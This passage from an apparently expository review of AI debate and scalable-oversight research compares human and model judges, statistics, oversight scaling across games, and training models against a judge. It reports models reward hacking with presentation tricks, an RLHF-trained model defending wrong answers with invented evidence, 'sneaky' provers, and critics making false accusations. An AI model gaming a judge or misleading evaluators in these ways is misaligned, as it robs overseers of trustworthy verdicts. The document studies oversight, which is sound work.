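| Debate | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Debate, later discussed with people | 127 | 66 (52.0%) | 80 (63.0%) | 21 of 61 | 7 of 66 |
| Debate, later discussed with AI models | 105 | 53 (50.5%) | 57 (54.3%) | 18 of 52 | 14 of 53 |
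| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

### Whether the judges beat a coin

People chose between two statements, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 53 times out of 92, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67%, so the main result doesn't rule out that people were guessing after the debate. Guessing would produce a result at least this far from an even split a little more than one time in six.

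The statistical evidence is stronger for the improvement than for the final figure. Nineteen people changed from wrong to right and only four from right to wrong. A split this uneven would be unlikely if debate had no effect, even after correcting for the many tests that Carro and colleagues ran (p = 0.028). But this group started well below 50%, while the other groups in the table started close to it, so some of the 16-point rise may be a return to normal after an unlucky start.

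Pooling all three groups that read a debate gives a better estimate. Of 324 judges, 157 were right before the debate and 190 after it, a rise from 48.5% to 58.6%. The interval for the final figure is 53% to 64%, which is above the rate expected from guessing. After the debate, 35% of the judges who started out wrong were right, while 16% of those who started out right were wrong. So people learned something from these debates, but the gain was closer to ten percentage points than to sixteen.

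Carro and colleagues report that debate improved accuracy significantly and consultancy didn't, but this doesn't establish that the two methods differ. Accuracy was 53 of 92 with debate and 39 of 80 with consultancy, a difference of nine percentage points, with a confidence interval from 6 points in consultancy's favour to 24 in debate's (p ≈ 0.25). Including all 324 judges lowers p only to about 0.11. Comparing the improvements in accuracy gives p ≈ 0.03 for the main group, but that result is helped by the group's low starting accuracy, and correcting for even one other test would push p above the usual 5% threshold.

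Consultancy led about four in ten people to change their answer, both among those who had started out right and among those who had started out wrong. This is what one would expect if they were responding to how convincing the adviser was rather than to the truth. Their average confidence still rose from 57% to 73%, more than it did after debates.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to a related statement. They had 89 people read a debate about one statement and then judge another about the same development. For example, a reader who learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed might then believe that a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight. These people were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as those who judged the statement they had seen debated. With so few judges, this result too is compatible with guessing.

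People who began with the wrong belief about a development stayed below 50% accuracy under every method, reaching at most 48% as individuals. Debate helped them more than it helped the others, but they also had more room to improve. None of the changes in these smaller groups is statistically significant after correction. The false statement in each pair was written to fit the wrong belief, so to answer correctly these judges had to reject both.

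The answer key is also open to doubt. Carro and colleagues took the true statements from reliable sources but had no experts check them. One statement they count as true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. They classify a person who thinks this hasn't been achieved yet as mistaken, but that person could reasonably mean that nobody has printed a working heart.

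They regard the simplicity of the task as a main limitation. The questions are hard only because people don't know the facts, and answering them doesn't require a long chain of reasoning. The debaters also argued for assigned statements, so the 57.6% figure applies to an average false claim and may be far too optimistic for one chosen by a trained debater.

### Voting and discussion

Human judges in the study reached their highest accuracy, 65.3%, when their votes were combined. After the experiments, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and combined the answers they had given before any discussion. A simple majority was right in 45 groups (62.5%). Weighting each vote in proportion to the voter's confidence gave the right answer in 47 (65.3%). A difference of two groups is far too small to show that weighting helps. The interval for the 65.3%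 runs from 54% to 75%.

Combining independent judgments is enough to explain the benefit of the simple majority. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 63% of the time. Groups of three are too small to show how many votes it would take before shared mistakes stopped further votes from helping.

Discussion raised people's confidence but did not clearly improve their accuracy. Groups of two to four people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes, while a researcher kept the conversation going. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, and their confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In another version, a person talked with two AI models, each arguing for one of the two statements. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, again a change within chance, and confidence rose by five points.

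### How reliable a verdict should be

Beth Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement of prover-estimator debate, argued for holding experiments with human judges to a different standard. She wants well-trained, well-informed judges who engage deeply with each debate, and she wants experimenters to ask whether the judges get the right answer "with very high reliability". The usual test of whether a method beats a baseline by a significant margin requires many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving replied that he had recently made the same point to a colleague, saying that high standards set Barnes's experiments apart from some later ones.

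Showing that judges are highly accurate can take far fewer trials than showing that debate beats consultancy. If judges are right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, experimenters need about 250 sessions of each to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. To show with 95% confidence that judges are right more than 95% of the time, they need only 59 verdicts without a mistake. The money for 500 quick sessions could pay for 59 long debates with eight times the effort in each.

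By that standard, none of the methods succeeded:

| Study and condition | Verdicts that were right | Wrong verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, debates between people | 84% | 16 |
| The same, where the judge was at least 95% sure | 88% | 12 |
| Recchia and colleagues, online research with guidance | 73% | 27 |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 57.6% | 42 |
| Carro and colleagues, votes weighted by confidence | 65.3% | 35 |
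| Carro and colleagues, judges who were at least 85% sure | 75% | 25 |

Barnes's team had aimed for more than 90% within ten minutes. Even the most confident 28% of Carro's judges were wrong a quarter of the time, so developers couldn't solve the problem by keeping only the confident verdicts.

The differences between judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment are encouraging. The two best judges got all 36 of their debates right, and the better half all reached at least 90%. Picking out the best performers afterwards exaggerates their skill, but a typical judge, who was right 84% of the time, would get 36 in a row right only about once in 500 attempts. These judges had also practised, and they learned the correct answer after each debate. Carro's judges were members of the public who read one exchange of about 600 words, so their results are weak evidence of what training could achieve.

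One argument against Barnes's standard is that verdicts in debate are meant to train AI systems, and a training signal can be useful even if it is noisy. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues against measuring how much a method improves judges' accuracy over consultancy. It proposes measuring the agent score difference instead, which is how much better an AI system scores by telling the truth than by lying. When one debater in each debate is right and the score is just a win or a loss, this difference is twice the judges' accuracy minus one. It is 68 percentage points in Michael's debates and 15 in the main group of Carro's. Over thousands of debates, even a 15-point advantage would reward honesty on average.

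An average can hide systematic errors, though. If judges always sided with the truth on 58 questions out of 100 and with the lie on the other 42, training would teach an AI system to be honest about the first kind of question and to lie about the second, and more training would make it better at both. Carro's experiment can't rule this out, because its main group had 92 judges for 100 pairs of statements, or about one judge per pair. The high reliability Barnes asks for would settle this more simply, because a judge who is right 99% of the time leaves few questions that an AI system could win by lying.

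### Whole questions and single steps

These experiments mostly measure how well people judge a whole question after a short exchange, which is different from judging a leaf question. In the supersonic debate, the answer depended on whether an airline had flown passengers faster than sound. If the debaters had narrowed their dispute, they would have ended on that claim, and a judge who could look it up would have settled it in a minute. Carro's judges couldn't look it up, and they had to notice for themselves that the answer depended on it.

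Narrowing the debate to a single claim would probably have prevented some of the mistakes in Michael's debates too, because the judge would have had fewer arguments to overlook and the rules would have decided when to stop. But in seven of the 24 wrong verdicts, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition of the judge's, and a judge can make that kind of mistake however narrow the debate is.

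## Experiments with models as judges, and with training against a judge

When a language model is the judge, researchers can run experiments that would be impractical with people. Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from models. Training an AI system also takes many verdicts. A run of 100 training steps with 512 debates per step needs 51,200 verdicts. At ten minutes per verdict, one person would need about 8,500 hours, or more than four working years.

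Researchers can also choose how much weaker a model judge is than the debaters. They can use a smaller model as the judge, or stop the judge from reasoning at length, while keeping the questions and rules the same. With human judges, they mostly have to create the gap by hiding a text from the judges or picking a subject the judges don't know.

Experiments that use a model as the judge don't test human judgment. A model doesn't get tired, and its training data may have included the answer. It has often learned from much the same text as the debaters, so it may miss the same errors they do.

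### Two stand-ins from 2018

Both original proposals included experiments in which software took the person's place. Irving and colleagues used a classifier that identifies handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the classifier. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

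So a judge that sees very little can do well if opposing debaters choose what it sees. But neither debater could fake a pixel, and the classifier acting as judge could already use each pixel as evidence. A human judge would first have to decide whether a debater's statement was true.

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five algorithmic tasks. In one, a fixed rule shuffles numbered items, and the model must predict where an item ends up after many shuffles. A short program finds where item 7 is after 40 shuffles by querying the model for its position after 20, then for where an item in that position ends up after another 20. The model learned the tasks from its own combined answers, and did so only modestly more slowly than a model trained directly on the correct answers.

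This showed that distillation can keep up while the answers it learns from are still improving. It couldn't show whether people can do their part of the process, because the program made no mistakes and the researchers had picked tasks with a known decomposition. The design therefore guaranteed coverage, accuracy and composition.

### How accuracy changes with the gap

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, programming, logic, questions about images, and questions about texts the judge couldn't see. On every kind of task, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to argue for an assigned answer. Compared with judges answering alone, debate helped when the text was hidden from the judge and gave mixed results on the other tasks. Stronger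 debaters made the judges somewhat more accurate.

Carro and colleagues point out that debate in that study could lower accuracy, both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when the judge and debaters were the same model. They suggest that debate may work best when the gap in ability is intermediate, so that the judge can learn from the debaters but is still able to evaluate what they say. That is worrying for the long run, because the gap between people and AI systems would keep growing beyond that intermediate range.

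Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, measured the gap with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9% against them. The researchers had models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to evade that oversight. They then calculated how well a chain of overseers would work, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one.

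| Game | Estimated success of the chain at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding hidden liars | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

Adding steps to the chain helps only up to a point, because every step has to succeed. Suppose the rules of a game give the overseer an advantage worth 400 points. Overseeing a system 400 points stronger in one step then succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time.

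The estimates for the chains come from curves fitted to single games. They also represent general ability as one number, though a human judge could be much better than a model at reading people and much worse at reading code. Still, even in the best of the four estimates, oversight fails about half the time.

### Critics who know more than the judge

The size of the gap may matter less than whether the judge can benefit from the debaters' arguments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on contest programming and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic commented on it and could agree or disagree. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was right.

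The baseline was open consultancy, which here meant leaving out the critic. Recchia and colleagues had called for this harder baseline in tests with people.

Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1 because a judge who accepts every solution can still have high accuracy. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", F1 combines how often the judge is right when giving that verdict with the share of solutions deserving it that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 74% of solutions are right, a judge who accepts every solution has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only about 0.43, because the judge never catches a wrong one.

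| Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate in macro-F1 | Correct verdicts where the judge did its own checking, consultancy and debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points | 99% and 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 63% and 13% | +14.0 points | 88% and 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, logic | 61% and 29% | +15.7 points | 100% and 100% |
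| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 68% and 59% | +1.4 points | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points | 67% and 53% |

The last two results are consistent with no effect. The first shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections as if they were testimony. The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

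Most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how many correct ones it rejected. A critic might, for instance, name an input on which a program gives the wrong output, and the judge can work through that case. Checking the case is effectively a leaf question, and the gpt-oss judge often didn't attempt it.

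Further rounds added little, since verdicts after the critic's first statement agreed with verdicts after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. In the successful pairs, the judge's final accuracy was within three points of the critic's. The judge made good use of the critic's knowledge, but the critic had not been trained to win. A judge that closely follows a helpful critic might also follow a misleading one.

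In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account of the work that adds mathematics, the same researchers say the judge must be above some threshold of capability. The threshold can't simply be the share of problems a judge solves alone, since the Gemini judge solved an eighth of its puzzles and benefited, while the gpt-oss judge solved 59% of its problems and didn't. (The puzzles were harder, so these rates don't rank the two models.)

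### The same debates before people and models

The experiment by Carro and colleagues allows the most direct comparison with people. They had models judge debates from the set that people had judged, about developments such as supersonic flight and nuclear fusion. People's accuracy had risen by about ten percentage points across the groups that read a debate, while the models' accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others.

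The models started with an advantage, because the facts were probably in their training data. To make them more like people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also ran a version in which they told each model to hold a certain belief about the development, true in half the cases and false in the rest.

| Judge | Accuracy before and after debate, no assigned belief | Accuracy before and after debate, assigned belief |
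|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | |

The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is too strong for these figures. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2's error rate fell from 15.2% to 9.6%, a drop of more than a third. People's errors fell by about a fifth. With an assigned belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by as many points as people did. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma got worse without an assigned belief, and Gemma's 25-point fall is the largest change in the table. Whether debate appears to help or harm can therefore depend on which model is the judge.

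An assigned belief is also a poor imitation of a human one. The instructions told the model to answer from the assigned point of view, but to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. A model that sticks to the false belief may be giving the first instruction more weight. GPT-5.2's accuracy went from 16.7% to 5.6% when it was told to hold a false belief, although it was the model that gained most reliably without an assigned one.

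Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Akbir Khan's experiment with hidden texts fits this view. Debate raised model judges' accuracy from 48% to 76% and people's from 60% to 88%, a gain of 28 points for both. People and models may respond alike when a debater can quote the decisive passage, but differently when they have to weigh an argument against what they already believe.

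Agreement among model judges can mislead. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Minority judges who were right gave in more often (25.8%) than those who were wrong (17.7%). When the panel had to agree, minority judges changed their answer 54% of the time, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

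Panels of seven different models did better, rising from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion. These panels also had more varied personas, so the gain may not come from mixing models. When the judges were copies of one model, increasing the panel from three to seven made no reliable difference, as expected if the judges make the same mistakes.

### Training against a stand-in for human approval

All the results so far concern models that nobody had trained to win over that particular judge. With training, the judge's errors become targets.

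*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is the clearest case involving people. It found that training raised human approval but barely changed correctness. The rewards came from an automatic stand-in for human approval, and the experimenters then had real people evaluate the results under time limits. The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In programming, it made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for and wrote code that was harder to read. It had not been trained on these evaluators' judgments, so at least some of the behavior that the automatic stand-in rewarded also misled people.

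Training can also make answers easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of model on school mathematics problems. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was right. A "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepted. They repeated this over several rounds, retraining the verifier each time to catch the sneaky prover's latest wrong solutions.

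People with little time then judged the solutions. As training went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. Both effects carried over from a small model to people. But the verifier could learn from its mistakes only because the researchers had the right answers, which an overseer lacks on harder problems.

In debate, the opponent is supposed to make up for the missing answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first report that training models to debate made a judge more accurate. An earlier attempt had found no significant gain. The judge was a model that couldn't read the stories the debaters argued about, and one debater was assigned a wrong answer.

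### Debate training with a judge that never changes

In August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better.) They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using only the verdicts of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems alone. The model in training started slightly below that rate and soon passed it.

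Each debate worked as follows:

1. Alice writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads it and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
4. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six of the eight favour her, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

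The same model played both roles and learned from both. The comparison runs had no Bob, and the judge saw only Alice's solution. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only for measurement, except in one run where they trained the model directly on those answers to show how well it could do.

They measured the judge by the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let TP and FN be the numbers of right answers the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN the numbers of wrong answers it accepts and rejects. Then

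MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 answers are right. If the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones, its score is 0.69 and Alice's average reward is also 0.69. If she then learns to make the judge accept 69 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones, her reward rises to 0.93 and the judge's score falls to 0.33, though she is no better at mathematics.

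Something similar happened in the runs without Bob. Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's score fell, and after a while her accuracy fell too. She learned presentation tricks that had nothing to do with the mathematics. The most common one appeared in about 90% of her solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

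With Bob, the judge's score held steady for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without him. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the right answers. The researchers consider the stability more important than the 2.1-point gain. Without right answers, developers couldn't tell when to stop training, and a method whose accuracy collapses after its peak would leave them with a worse model than the one they had at the peak.

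Slower learning in the debate runs complicates this. To keep two players stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in those runs, and only half of the training went into Alice's solutions. Slower learning could by itself delay reward hacking, and a one-player run at the same slow rate would show by how much. However, Alice did learn in the debate runs, where she reached a higher peak. Matches between earlier and later versions of the players also suggest that both had mostly stopped improving after about 40% of the training, and that neither found a winning trick late in training.

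### What made the difference

Bob, the critic, had to learn along with Alice. In early experiments, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. Bob also needed a word limit. Without one, his critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate, because the judge was swayed by length. The DeepMind researchers think debate training leads players to hack the judge unless something restrains them. The limit was 150 words, which is too short to explain some real errors.

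The rewards determined how the models behaved, and instructions made little difference. The researchers told one version of Bob to be an honest broker who confirms correct solutions, and another to present the strongest case against Alice, but both ended up equally adversarial. A version of Alice told to give wrong answers soon ignored that instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as the other versions.

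The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Hacking then appeared sooner, but letting Alice answer Bob's critique made up for much of the loss. Three turns with the weak judge led to nearly the same accuracy as two with the normal judge. This supports the hope that a debate can compensate for a less able judge. The debates were unattractive, though, because Bob often made false accusations and Alice replied in emphatic, accusing language.

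In one failed alternative, the researchers asked Alice to set out her solution in short numbered steps, so that the judge could check one small piece at a time. Her accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary runs without Bob and then fell faster. They suspect that keeping to the format took effort away from the mathematics. The judge still gave one verdict on the whole solution, so this isn't a full test of decomposition, but it shows that small steps don't protect a judge from a model trained against it.

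Another experiment tested whether the truth is easy to argue for. The researchers trained Bob with the right answers available. He learned to do well when he only had to say whether Alice's solution was correct, but he improved slowly when he was rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They tentatively attribute the difference to a noisy or stubborn judge.

Learning to win the judge's approval also carried over to new problems better than learning mathematics did. The model did much better on the training problems than on fresh ones when it trained on right answers, but the difference was small when it trained on the judge's verdicts. The DeepMind team's explanation is that a judge has much the same weaknesses whatever the question, while mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a few exploitable questions in a training set could teach a model a habit it uses everywhere.

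### A critic that defeats correct answers

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its experiment with one from earlier in 2026, which used a similar game with smaller models on easier competition problems and had less encouraging results. In the earlier experiment, the proposer's accuracy rose during training, and with a weak judge it rose more than it did without a critic. But the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh and emotional terms, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers. A stronger judge also came to reject more correct answers, but later in training.

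The critic in that game gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic also spoke last, and the rules did not penalize false accusations.

The proposer kept improving even though the judge was so often wrong, because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem and rewards the ones that do better than average. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, and half the attempts are right. The average is 85%, so right answers score five points above it and wrong ones five below. If the critic's attacks then push the two rates down to 15% and 5%, right answers still score five points above average, so training still rewards them.

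So a judge whose verdicts are useless can still be useful for training. Developers who only wanted a better proposer might accept that. But anyone who read the debate to learn whether a solution was correct would be badly misled, and on problems without known answers they would have no warning.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain their different outcomes. The DeepMind researchers used more capable models, harder problems and a tight word limit on Bob. They also point out that the starting model in the other experiment could already solve most of its problems, so that team weakened it by limiting how long it could reason. The other team showed results from only one random starting point, so neither the rise in accuracy nor the speed of the judge's decline is well established.

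No training experiment has yet fairly tested the protocols designed to handle obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a version of prover-estimator debate and report that it consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. Their models had only about one billion parameters and sometimes couldn't produce a valid probability. They also trained the estimator to match a larger model's labels for whether the subclaims were true, whereas in the theory the estimator's score is the opposite of the prover's. The failure is therefore weak evidence about how the original protocol would do with capable models.

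### From model judges to people

Some of these results apply to real oversight even if people don't resemble models, because in practice a model that imitates human judges would decide most training debates. That judge model will have weaknesses of its own, and the training experiments show how quickly another model can find them. Good human judgment doesn't prevent this, because no person is judging the debate when the judge model makes its mistake. Developers would need people to keep checking a sample of its verdicts, especially late in training, when the debates no longer look like the ones it learned from.

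Some of the tricks that worked on the judge in the DeepMind runs would probably put a person off, but people, like the judge, respond to length and confident language. Training against an automatic judge made people worse at judging in one of the two 2024 experiments with human evaluators, and had effects in both directions in the other. Neither experiment had a critic who could warn the evaluators.

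The two conditions that Elasky and colleagues identified can be applied to people too. The first may get easier to meet as AI systems improve, because a critic far more capable than a person will often know better whether a solution is right. The second is more doubtful, because Ought's judges tended to believe what they read, and Recchia's participants took a failure to find mistakes as support for the model's answer. People who don't check the critic's claims would, like the gpt-oss judge, get no benefit from having the answer in front of them.

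Carro's experiment suggests that a model judge can be a poor guide to how well debate works with people. If Gemma had been the only judge, debate would have looked harmful, and if GPT-5.2 had been, debate would have looked better than it did with people. The debaters argued assigned positions and weren't trained against the judge, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would keep judging accurately for longer than models once the debaters had learned to win.

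Researchers could test that without collecting 50,000 human verdicts. They could train debaters against a model judge, as DeepMind did, then ask people to judge debates from the beginning, middle and end of training. If people were right 80% of the time at the start and 65% at the end, about 140 verdicts from each stage would probably be enough to detect the fall. The experiment would also show whether people's accuracy drops at the same point in training as the model judge's.
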